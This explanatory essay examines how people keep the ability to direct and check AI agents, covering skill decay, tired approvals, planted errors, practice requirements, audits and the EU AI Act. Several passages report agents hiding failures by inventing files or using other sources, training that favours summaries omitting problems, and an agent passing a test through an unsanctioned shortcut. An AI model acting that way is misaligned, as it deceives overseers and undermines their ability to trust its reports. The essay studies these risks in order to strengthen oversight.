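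Without such channels, the results can be terrible. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen describes how local officials competed to report large harvests during the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961, with no free press or opposition to contradict them. As the famine approached its peak, the government believed it had 100 million more tons of grain than it actually had. The leaders had complete authority and plenty of reports, but fear and ambition had distorted those reports. These pressures don't apply to an agent sorting mail, but people who rely only on its reports would lack their main source of correction, much as the leaders did.

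One independent observation, such as a visit to a restaurant, might raise a doubt that a year of reports had not. In the drifting-goal example, a direct observation with the original error variance of 1 would differ from the misled team's estimate by three days on average, which is more than two standard deviations.

The 39% figure doesn't show that the right plan was among those users saw. Suppose the agent offers a new plan after each rejection, and users reject 39% of those too. Then 61% of users accept the first plan, 85% have accepted one by the second, and 94% by the third. The average user sees about 1.6 plans. If all the plans are meant to reduce abandoned bookings, rejecting some won't bring the customers who can't climb stairs to the user's attention.

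Anthropic also doesn't report why users rejected the plans. A user might reject a plan because it uses the wrong programming language, which is a judgment about the method, or because they realize the feature shouldn't exist, which changes the goal.

The booking team has some of the protections a board has. Its sales figures come from its bank, and a rival service might attract customers who need accessible tables. But there are few such customers, and losing them might not show up in sales for a long time, if ever. The restaurant's staff already know about the stairs, but their message went to an agent, so what the team learns from them depends on whether it deliberately keeps open a channel that bypasses its agents.

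## Whether the division of labor holds over time

An arrangement that works well today can gradually weaken. When the agents are reliable, the four people on the booking team have less reason to inspect the work, so they may get less practice at finding faults. Their corrections would then become less useful, giving them a reason to delegate more and inspect even less.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* illustrates the argument with a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing contracts. Each time the lawyer hands over more work, they have less recent experience to draw on in the next review. The argument sounds plausible, but the evidence is much better for some of its steps than for others.

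### How much of the loop researchers have measured

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents lead to less inspection | Measured, mostly within single sessions | People who watched steadily reliable automation missed most of its failures, and recruiters with a better algorithm put in less effort |
| Less inspection leads to less practice | Mostly argued | Skipping a check removes one chance to practice, but people may practice elsewhere |
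| Less practice leads to less useful human input | Partly measured | Pilots with less recent practice flew worse by hand, and people who know their subject get more from coding agents. The colonoscopy results are mixed |
| Less useful input leads to more delegation | Mostly argued | People rely more on AI that does well, but no study shows that they do so because their own skill has faded |

The last link, from lost skill to more delegation, is the most doubtful. In Anthropic's coding sessions, experts handed over more work per prompt than novices did, so skill can also lead people to delegate. An expert may delegate a task because the result is easy to check, while someone who has lost the skill has to delegate it. Only the second kind of delegation completes the loop, and a count of delegated tasks includes both kinds without distinguishing them.

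The links also work at different speeds. In the flight simulator, people began to miss failures after about 20 minutes, but an experienced programmer might take years to lose the ability to diagnose a fault. Nobody has followed the same people through all four links.

### A small model with two resting points

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that the whole loop exists and shows what could happen. Skill runs from 0 to 1, and

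skill next period = 0.9 × skill now + 0.1 × share of work people still do.

People delegate 20% of the work when their skill is at least 0.6 and 90% when it is lower. Under this formula, skill stops changing once it equals the share of work that people do themselves. It therefore settles at either 0.8, if they delegate 20%, or 0.1, if they delegate 90%.

Suppose the booking team is at 0.8 when a big launch forces it to delegate 90% for a few periods. Afterward it returns to its usual rule:

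| Periods of 90% delegation | Skill at the end | What happens afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | Skill returns to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.67 | Skill returns to 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.61 | Skill returns to 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.56 | Skill falls to 0.1 |

After four periods, the team's skill is below 0.6, so under its usual rule it keeps delegating 90% of the work even though the launch is over. Its skill doesn't recover without intervention. If someone steps in at once and has the team do 80% of the work, skill is back above 0.6 after two periods. If skill started at 0.1, reaching that level with the team doing the same share would take 12 periods.

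The trap depends on how people change their delegation as skill changes. If the team always delegated half of its work, skill would settle at 0.5 from any starting point. Skill would also have only one resting point, at about 0.33, if the share of work people do rose evenly from 10% at no skill to 80% at full skill. It can have two resting points only if, at some skill level, losing 0.1 of skill reduces the share of work people do by more than 10 percentage points.

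The threshold also has to lie between the two resting points. Better agents could raise it, since people would need more skill to outperform them. With a threshold of 0.75, a single busy period would trap the team at the lower resting point. Above 0.8, the higher resting point would disappear and the team would decline even without a launch.

The model also assumes that people learn only by doing the work and that the team neither trains anyone nor notices its skill declining. A team that tested its skill every few periods and changed its rule in response could avoid the trap.

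### What more general models add

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) proves a similar result without a sudden threshold. In its model, people delegate more when the AI does better than they do and less when it does worse. Depending on where they start, they end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and complete delegation. If delegation is fixed, there is only one stable outcome.

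For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the dividing line is

p = (1 − a) / (1 − a + Δa),

where p is the share of work delegated, a is the skill that the person and the AI have in common, and Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. With Δ = 2 and a = 0.5, a person who delegates more than a third of the work slides into dependence. With a = 0.8, the limit is only 11%. More generally, Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI leaves more starting points from which people lose their skill.

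They also prove that AI help can improve results at first and later leave them worse than if the person had never used it. But in their model, someone who practices alone approaches perfect skill and eventually overtakes any imperfect AI. In work where people can't overtake the AI, they might lose their skill and still get better results with it.

Huang and Vishnoi still found both outcomes when they changed other assumptions, for example by making the AI good at some tasks and poor at others. When people also learned by studying the AI's output, they kept more skill in the lower outcome. If this learning was as strong as forgetting, they kept half as much skill as the AI had. Someone on the booking team who reads the agents' code carefully might therefore lose less skill than the simple model implies.

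Other models include some of the same links as assumptions. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) treats AI help as a perfect substitute for a person's effort, so more help automatically means less effort and lower skill in the long run. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), workers get little practice at taking over if the AI never fails, and little useful output to learn from if it never works. These models help explain how skill could decline, but they can't show that people who use agents practice less.

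Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to connect a similar model to data from education, colonoscopy, navigation and aviation. In each field, they chose a rate of forgetting to match a single observed decline, which many other models could also match. For aviation, they treated 38% of pilots failing a test as a 38% loss of skill.

In one simulation, human skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert performance. By the same paper's measure, GPT-4 passed that level in March 2023. Later studies of doctors and programmers have found smaller and more mixed effects, although a slow decline in skill could still be under way. The 85% figure is too speculative to use as a warning level.

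### When tired approvals become training data

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, describes another feedback loop, involving the companies that train agents. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users disapprove. A tired reviewer approves quickly and may accept any explanation that reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training rewards work that is easy to approve.

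Suppose the coding agent can describe the shortened booking form either in a full account that includes the lost box, which a reviewer may ask about, or in a short summary that covers only the faster form and the passing tests. If tired reviewers approve the summary more often, training will favor summaries like it, even if nobody at the developer wants this, and later reviewers won't read about the box.

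An agent might also learn which failures people tend to catch. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that couldn't complete a task hid the failure by inventing files or using a different source from the one requested. If an agent could predict what a reviewer would skip, it could hide a problem there.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", which seems right. They cite no case in which tired reviewers' approvals changed how an agent behaved after training, though the evidence that users prefer flattering models makes the loop plausible. They also note that developers increasingly use ratings from AI models instead of from people. This would weaken the loop, since fewer training signals would come from tired reviewers, but it would also give attentive reviewers less chance to correct the agents.

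### Whether adaptation, tools or alignment would break the loop

Some people expect users to adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and the person has to follow a plan with many steps. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They also cite users' reports of their own fading attention and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI.

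The comparison with search engines is a good reason not to expect people to adapt automatically. The brain study is much weaker evidence, because writing an essay is a different task from overseeing an agent. People have begun to adapt, but often by switching off permission requests or handing them to an AI checker. This can make the work safer without giving anyone more practice.

Others think better explanations and clearer records will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools can help, but say a reviewer needs attention and judgment to use an explanation, and long use of agents may weaken both. An explanation can also be wrong, or make people trust the agent too much. And no display can fix an overly long working day or a reviewer's lack of necessary knowledge.

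This is a good answer to the case for explanations, but it is less convincing about tools that don't rely on a person's judgment, such as the AI checker that stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But Gan and Gan's model shows how such a checker can reduce errors while making people less able to take over from it. So better tools may be enough for good results in normal operation and still leave the loop in place.

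The most ambitious objection is that alignment, meaning training AI to do what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated AI dependable enough to work without oversight, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible, because people have conflicting needs. They argue that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if people prefer confident, agreeable answers.

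The legal point shows only that companies must provide oversight, and the rules can change if oversight stops being useful. The point about conflicting needs is more lasting, because even a perfectly obedient agent would need someone to decide how much slower a form may become for most customers to help a few. An aligned agent might ask the team, which would be a great improvement, but the team would need to know enough to answer.

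### Airline pilots and chess players

Airliners once carried navigators and flight engineers. Automation took over most of their work, but two pilots have remained for decades. *Can AI Make Your Job More Interesting?* (Paschkewitz and Patt, 2020) describes an attempt to reduce the crew further, a project called Alias in which the US military research agency DARPA replaced one of two people in a cockpit with an automated assistant. The assistant was better than people at some difficult maneuvers, such as landing with a failed engine, and a novice could fly a helicopter from a tablet.

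Attempts to automate other parts of the job failed. On a flight to an oil rig, the pilot had to understand what the customer wanted, turn it into a plan and think far ahead. Paschkewitz and Patt, who worked at DARPA, said this was easy for a person but so varied that trying to program it "proved futile". This work resembles the steering that people are supposed to keep doing when they work with agents. But the result predates current language models, and an agent can now ask a customer about a trip and draw up a plan.

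Pilots also remain because rules require them and because a crew can't stop an aircraft in midair to work out what went wrong. Their long history shows that institutions can preserve a human role, but Casner and colleagues' tests suggest that pilots can keep the role while losing some of the skills it needs.

Chess went differently. A computer beat the world champion in a match in 1997, but for years afterward a person working with a chess program could beat both grandmasters and programs playing alone. According to Paschkewitz and Patt, people contributed to these "freestyle" tournaments by managing the clock, deciding when to switch from standard moves to the program's calculations, and looking for weaknesses in the opponent's program. By 2020, programs played so well that human judgment no longer helped.

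People invented the goal of chess and kept choosing it unchanged, but this didn't preserve their role in reaching it. A person could give a chess program the goal of winning and still do nothing to improve its chances.

Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so players don't have to question the aim of the game, but the booking team has to ask whether reducing abandoned bookings is the right aim. Similarly, Paschkewitz and Patt expect dividing tasks between people and machines to work in fields like aviation, where tasks and objectives are clearly defined, but doubt that it will work where people still have to learn what the objectives should be.

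People still play chess against one another without computer help because they enjoy it, so they keep practicing a skill they no longer need for finding the best move. Few people will keep fixing payment code for enjoyment, so an employer would have to pay for the practice.

### The case that people will keep steering

One view is that the division will last because machines can't settle what people should want. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the division as "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel" in a 2025 essay of that title on his website. He proposes that people carefully judge a small sample of questions while competing AI models answer all of them. The models that agree best with people's judgments would have the most influence on the remaining questions.

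Asking people to review a sample has an advantage over asking them to approve everything, because they can give a few questions proper attention. If someone selects the sample at random, the agents can't choose which cases people see. It also helps that people who know a subject still get better results from agents than people who don't.

But a sample covers only questions somebody has asked. If every question is about how fast customers complete the form, careful judges can answer all of them without learning about the stairs. The scheme also depends on the judges staying knowledgeable, but doesn't ensure that they do.

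In February 2026, Buterin proposed a different arrangement for online organizations whose members vote on thousands of decisions (Rodrigues, 2026). Personal AI models, trained on each member's values, would cast routine votes and flag only critical issues for people. Members could then have a say in far more decisions than they have time to study. However, such a model would select what its owner learns, as an agent that sorts mail does.

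The steering-wheel view gives good reasons for people to keep the authority to choose goals. But the chess teams show that this authority doesn't guarantee people a useful role in the work, and the benefits that expertise brings today may not last.

### The case that the human role erodes step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. In its account, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human labor and thought, which creates an incentive to look after people.

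AI could weaken both. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a strong reason to listen to them, and it would have less reason if it relied on taxes from AI companies instead. A loss of influence in one area can also spread, because companies that earn more from AI can spend more on shaping laws and public opinion. Living standards might rise meanwhile, which would make the loss harder to notice.

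Competition drives much of this process. The booking team may want to spend Friday mornings reading unsorted mail, but a rival that skips this can put the time into new features. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind those that give AI more control. This can happen without anyone being lazy or careless, and even a team that understands the loop might be unable to leave it without losing ground to competitors.

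They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment". If people expect AI to take over a task, employers stop training for it and students stop learning it before AI can do it well. The shortage of skilled people then makes automation more necessary. The loop can therefore start before agents are reliable, and could leave someone like Ben without the skills. Anthropic's smaller share of junior hires fits this account, but it could also reflect work that agents already do well.

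*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause in AI development could give schools and employers time to adjust. Oversight also isn't always a competitive disadvantage. A company that charges customers twice will soon lose them, so companies have reason to keep checking for that fault. They have much less reason to look for harm to a few customers who leave without complaining. Competition may therefore preserve some checks but remove the ones that would have led the booking team to a better goal.

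### The case for letting AI decide

The loop matters less if people would be better off letting AI make some decisions. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

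Mills also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that where lives or safety are at stake, people should want AI to take over. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

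Leaders at other companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over from people. According to The Harvard Crimson's 2026 article *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”...*, he thinks people share this view because a handover seems inevitable, not because they agree it would be good. This matters for the loop because people who think a handover is inevitable have little reason to maintain their skills.

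Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he opposed AI governing society but distinguished this from AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought automating such tasks was often desirable, but that companies might need to slow down or stop when automation threatens severe job losses or when AI develops its successors without enough supervision.

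Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

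The comparison with self-driving cars is strong where the same conditions hold as in driving. Passengers choose the destination, almost everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and police and hospitals record crashes independently of the car. If an AI causes fewer deaths than human drivers under those conditions, it would be hard to defend keeping a person at the wheel just to preserve a human role. The booking team had no similar independent record of the harm its form did.

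Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is clear at the extremes, but shortening the form falls between them. It was a software task that also decided who could use the service. Thousands of such tasks could change how a society treats people without anyone voting to let AI govern.

Castro also reports that Amodei argued against giving up legitimacy or self-determination to gain efficiency or security. On this view, people may have good reason to keep making a decision themselves even when AI would make it better, much as citizens may prefer an elected government to a more efficient dictator. This is a better defense of the human role than the claim that people will always decide more wisely, because it still holds as AI improves. But it only gives people a reason to keep their authority. They would still have to maintain the knowledge to use it, and that effort becomes harder to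 justify on results alone as agents get better.

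## What can keep people able to direct and check, and what it costs

Suppose the four people on the booking team set aside every Friday morning, about a tenth of their week, to stay capable of directing their agents. They could review the agents' work more carefully, practice their own skills or read what customers write. None of these can replace the others, because a rested reviewer may still lack the skill to see a fault, and even a skilled reviewer who doesn't read customers' messages may never learn about the stairs.

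### Fewer and larger decisions

Someone who approves 200 small commands a day will probably stop reading them, so a team can ask for fewer decisions that each deserve some thought. Mitchell and colleagues list several ways to do this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. An organization can specify what an agent may do without approval, let software check whatever needs no judgment, and have the agent finish a unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together. People can also review the plan before the work starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they do think about them.

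When each decision covers more steps, mistakes surface later. If an agent misunderstands the first of 40 steps, the reviewer finds out after the fortieth. Reviewers may also skim a long batch. Mitchell and colleagues don't estimate how much any of their measures helps.

Reviewing the plan also doesn't catch problems that arise afterward. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare fruit flies' speed with a light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed.

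The plan was sound and the answer was acceptable, so the researchers found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps after the run, which Passi and Singh call post-hoc auditing. This takes a lot of reading. In a study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about half an hour. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

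They recommend showing people a few telling signs instead of everything, so that people can catch problems while an agent is still working. In another task, an agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment. The lead researcher looked first at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines rose and fell together, something had gone wrong. The plot would not reveal every error, though. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, and an agent that overlooks this when it moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks normal.

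Someone had to know how flies walk to choose that plot. For the booking team, a list of everything a change removes from the screen might serve the same purpose as the plot. The list would have shown the missing box in one line, and a reader who knew what customers wrote there could have objected.

People can also put in more effort before the agent starts, which Passi and Singh call steering. They can restrict its access to files, limit its computing time or describe the method it should follow. The laboratory's members disagreed about how much the prompt should describe. With a short prompt, the agent had to choose the method itself, which made its assumptions easier to see. A long prompt gave it intermediate steps and ready-made code, and the project's supervisor worried that this would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short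 prompt, but the long one cost more to run.

Outside a test, it's fine for the prompt to contain the solution, but someone has to write it. If the booking team had to list every purpose of a form before an agent could shorten it, writing the list might take longer than shortening the form, and the list would include stairs only if someone already knew about them.

### What people do when asked to oversee

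Even when people are given a well-designed set of decisions to make, they may not do the job their employer has in mind. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 experienced graders 82 test answers that an AI model had marked. The graders had 20 minutes to check the marks, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless.

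Afterward, they thought it would be better to check only some of the answers, such as those with no marks or full marks. One participant, who had looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly, enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group. But the choice of what to check also affects which errors get through. Someone who looks only for unfair fails won't find a student who passed by mistake.

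The graders then designed better screens on paper. They wanted to know exactly what their role was and how the AI reached its marks. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful and to have contact with colleagues and the AI. Two groups left out the button for accepting each answer because it encouraged people to mark everything again. Another group wanted to start with the answers the AI was least sure about, which would leave the AI's confident mistakes for last. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers, which its members expected to find very motivating.

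Faas and colleagues point out that these wishes can conflict. Bringing overseers closer to the students may make the overseers' work more meaningful but also overload them, and an AI with a friendly character may be pleasant to work with but harder to judge impartially. Nobody tested the paper designs, so the study shows what graders want but not which screen helps them catch errors. Although the graders' habit of marking every answer themselves is inefficient, it keeps them in practice. A screen that ends the habit would save time but might leave them less skilled.

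### Planted errors

People tend to miss problems that almost never occur, so an organization can make them more common by adding artificial ones. Airport security services use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. Gan and Gan note that software testers also plant faults and reactor operators train on simulated emergencies.

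The ideal reviewer from the earlier calculation shows what planting might achieve. This reviewer has a d′ of 2 and treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose one real change in 1,000 is faulty:

| Planted faults per 1,000 real changes | Real faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Fewer than 1 |
| 19 | 58% | 36 |
| 110 | 85% | 172 |

Reviewers catch more real faults because they now expect faults and object on weaker evidence. At the middle level, the team would handle about 40 planted faults and 75 false alarms for each additional real fault caught. That could be worthwhile for a payment system but far too much work for the color of a button.

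The calculation assumes that reviewers can't tell planted faults from real ones and care just as much about missing either kind. A planted fault harms nobody, so the employer has to give people a reason to care, usually by scoring them. The employer could then respond to missed faults with a break, a change of task or more training. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the scores to judge performance, and that people learn to satisfy whatever employers measure. The same problems apply to tracking how long reviewers spend on each change, since a reviewer can leave a page open without reading it.

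Someone also has to invent realistic faults and remove them before release. People can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. The booking team could plant double charges, but it had no reason to plant a missing box until it heard about the stairs.

### Thinking first, and taking a task back

People may judge more independently if they form an opinion before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs to encourage this. Some participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this problem most, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited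 more.

The dislike is a practical problem because people turn off features that annoy them, as many Claude Code users did with permission requests. People might keep using a milder version. Before opening the agent's monthly summary of customer messages, each member of the booking team could write down what they expect it to contain. This takes a few minutes, and the team could later use the notes to see how often it was surprised. The exercise would do little for someone who has had no contact with customers and can only guess.

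Another approach is to return an automated task to people for a while. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tried this in 1996 with the kind of flight simulator in which people had overlooked a steady machine's failures. Partway through, some participants briefly had to watch the engine gauges themselves. After the computer took over again, they caught more of its failures than participants who had not taken a turn.

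People can easily take back the job of reading engine gauges, because anyone who knows the task can start at once. Someone who takes back the payment code must first find out what the agents have changed since a person last worked on it. The longer the team waits, the more work this takes, which will tempt the team to wait even longer.

### Required practice

A short period of manual work may restore attention, but keeping a skill takes regular practice, and regulators in some industries require it. Gan and Gan report that a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay on active status. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job. Operators also take an operating test and practice specified emergencies every year. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs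 and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

The minimum for reactor operators is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, slightly more than the 52 hours each member of the booking team would spend on Friday mornings. But the operators spend those hours on ordinary work that the plant needs anyway, whereas the booking team would be doing by hand what its agents could do faster.

Hours and landings are also easy to count, but they don't show which skills a pilot still has. A pilot could make three landings and still leave most of the planning and navigation to the computer, the skills that had faded more in Casner and colleagues' tests. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient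 at manual flying and had limited means of finding out how often they did it.

Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for people who check AI. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without AI, take regular tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision for a time if they fell below the minimum. The minimum would depend on what they must be able to detect, not on a number of hours. Exercises could replace some of the real work. In medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But a designed exercise may leave out the unusual cases that come up in real work.

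The effect of such rules is hard to measure because every licensed operator follows them, which leaves no comparison group. An employer would also have trouble enforcing a ban on AI during practice, as Shen and Tamkin did in their early trials.

### Measuring what people can still catch

The tests in Gan and Gan's proposal are meant to find out whether the practice is enough. The organization first chooses a kind of error, the share of those errors people must catch without the checker, and the share of sound work they may wrongly reject. These choices fix the sensitivity people need:

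d′ = z(1 − false-alarm rate) + z(share of errors caught).

Catching 90% of errors with 5% false alarms requires a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93, which squares to 8.56. In Gan and Gan's illustration, people without special training contribute 0.25 of that 8.56, so the other 8.31 must come from the reviewers' skill. The organization with the middle checker in their simulation had only 2.46.

Reviewers then examine new cases, some faulty and some sound, with the checker and without it. The difference between the two squared scores measures how much the checker helps these reviewers. The organization also tests the checker alone. If reviewers gain less from the checker than expected from its own score, they may be deferring to it, or they and the checker may be relying on the same evidence. Repeating the checker's test on current work can also reveal unnoticed failures in the checker.

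Detecting a small loss takes many test cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, an organization whose true d′ is 1.645 gets an estimate with a standard error of about 0.25, or 0.8 for the squared score. That is precise enough to distinguish its squared score of 2.71, including the baseline, from the 8.56 it needs, but far too imprecise to detect the loss of 0.37 in one period in Gan and Gan's illustration. Detecting a loss that small at two standard errors would take two tests, each with nearly 4,000 faulty cases and as many sound ones.

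Raising only the number of sound cases, to 400, lowers the standard error of d′ from 0.25 to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and a short test captures few. A team of four could still tell whether it is badly unprepared, but it couldn't track its decline from month to month. It would have to test at longer intervals, over which the decline would be larger, or pool its results with other teams'.

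### How large a reserve people need

A team that discovers it is unprepared can start training, but training takes time to have an effect. Gan and Gan work out how much skill an organization must already have when its checker fails. Let the skill it needs be 1, suppose it loses 10% of its skill each period, and suppose new training first helps four periods after the failure. People then have to manage with what they have for the current period and the next three:

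| Periods since the checker failed | Skill if it starts at 1 | Skill if it starts at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

In general, the starting skill must be at least

need / q^(L − 1),

where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before training helps. Here that is 1/0.9³, or 1.372. If training took 12 periods, the organization would need to start with about 3.2 times the required skill.

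An organization that could catch exactly 90% of errors when the checker failed would catch about 81% three periods later. To meet the 90% requirement throughout, it would need enough reserve to catch about 96% when the checker failed.

The reserve can be smaller if more people are already in training, or if checking by hand during the interruption keeps people in practice. An organization can also temporarily accept more false alarms. If it tolerates a rate of 20% instead of 5%, the skill needed to catch 90% of errors falls from 8.31 to 4.26. The booking team can pause its releases, but a hospital can't stop seeing patients as easily, so the same reserve may be essential for the hospital and a waste of money for the booking team.

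### Information that does not pass through the agents

All these measures help people judge the work they see. But to find out whether the goal itself is wrong, the booking team needs an independent source of information. The simplest option is to read some raw messages, chosen by a person or a plain random-number program rather than by the agents.

Suppose 1% of messages reveal a certain problem. The chance that a random sample of n messages includes none of them is about 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the team needs

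0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

That makes 299 messages. At half a minute each, reading them takes about two and a half hours. The team could read 75 every Friday and finish in four weeks, with most of each morning left over.

Finding rarer problems requires reading many more messages. If only 0.3% of messages mention stairs, like the six in 2,000 in the earlier example, the reader needs to sample about 1,000. If the sample comes from a single month's 2,000 messages, nearly 800 are enough, because the reader never draws the same one twice. The reader may also see a message but miss why it matters. If that happens half the time, finding a problem that affects 1% of messages requires reading about 600. Reading at random therefore works reasonably well for discovering fairly common problems but poorly for very rare ones.

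It also can't reveal problems that nobody writes down. People can find such problems by visiting restaurants and talking to customers, but they can make only a few visits. If a problem affects 1% of customers, five conversations with randomly chosen customers have less than a 5% chance of including someone who has it. The team would do better to seek out customers who are likely to be missing from its figures, such as those with disabilities, and ask them to try the new form.

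An outside auditor can check what the team has overlooked or would prefer not to know. Passi and Singh recommend that, before adopting an agent, organizations secure the right to an audit, including access to the relevant logs and an independent assessment. Organizations should also decide beforehand what counts as an incident, and include cases like the fly experiment, where the result was acceptable but the method was not. The auditor should compare the agent's account of its work with the raw record of its actions.

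Auditors cost money and may know less about the work than the people they audit. An auditor who checks the booking form against the same incomplete tests will pass it, as the AI checker did. But unlike all four members of the booking team, an auditor doesn't gain from a quick release. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of separation, but a very small company can hardly achieve it with its own staff.

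### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duties on human oversight. They cover only systems that the law classifies as high-risk, such as those that mark students' work. *Article 14* of the Act requires companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

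Some of these duties are weaker than they look. Training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias in the research Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, so being aware of it may change little. Passi and Singh point out that a stop button is useful only to someone who can tell when to press it. The most specific rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

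The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organizations must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months, which an auditor could then read. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes an asymmetric division of responsibility between the companies that provide AI and the organizations that use it.

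Neither article explains how people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work. A company that appointed an excellent reviewer would not have to test that person again three years later under either article. The articles also don't set a minimum amount of practice like the one for reactor operators.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Most systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

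### Who pays when a competitor skips these measures

The booking team's Friday mornings take up a tenth of its working time. Customers comparing the team with a rival will see the rival's extra features, but not that it skips the practice. So the team would bear the whole burden, while part of the benefit would go to people who may never learn that the practice protected them.

Suppose a rule requires organizations to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In Gan and Gan's model, an organization that bears all the harm from its errors has no extra costs with either of the two weaker checkers, because it would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, its costs rise by about 15%. For an organization that bears only 30% of the harm, the rule raises costs with every checker, and the increase is about six times as large with the best checker as with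 the weakest. Companies that have excellent AI and can leave most of the damage to others will therefore be the most reluctant to follow such a rule.

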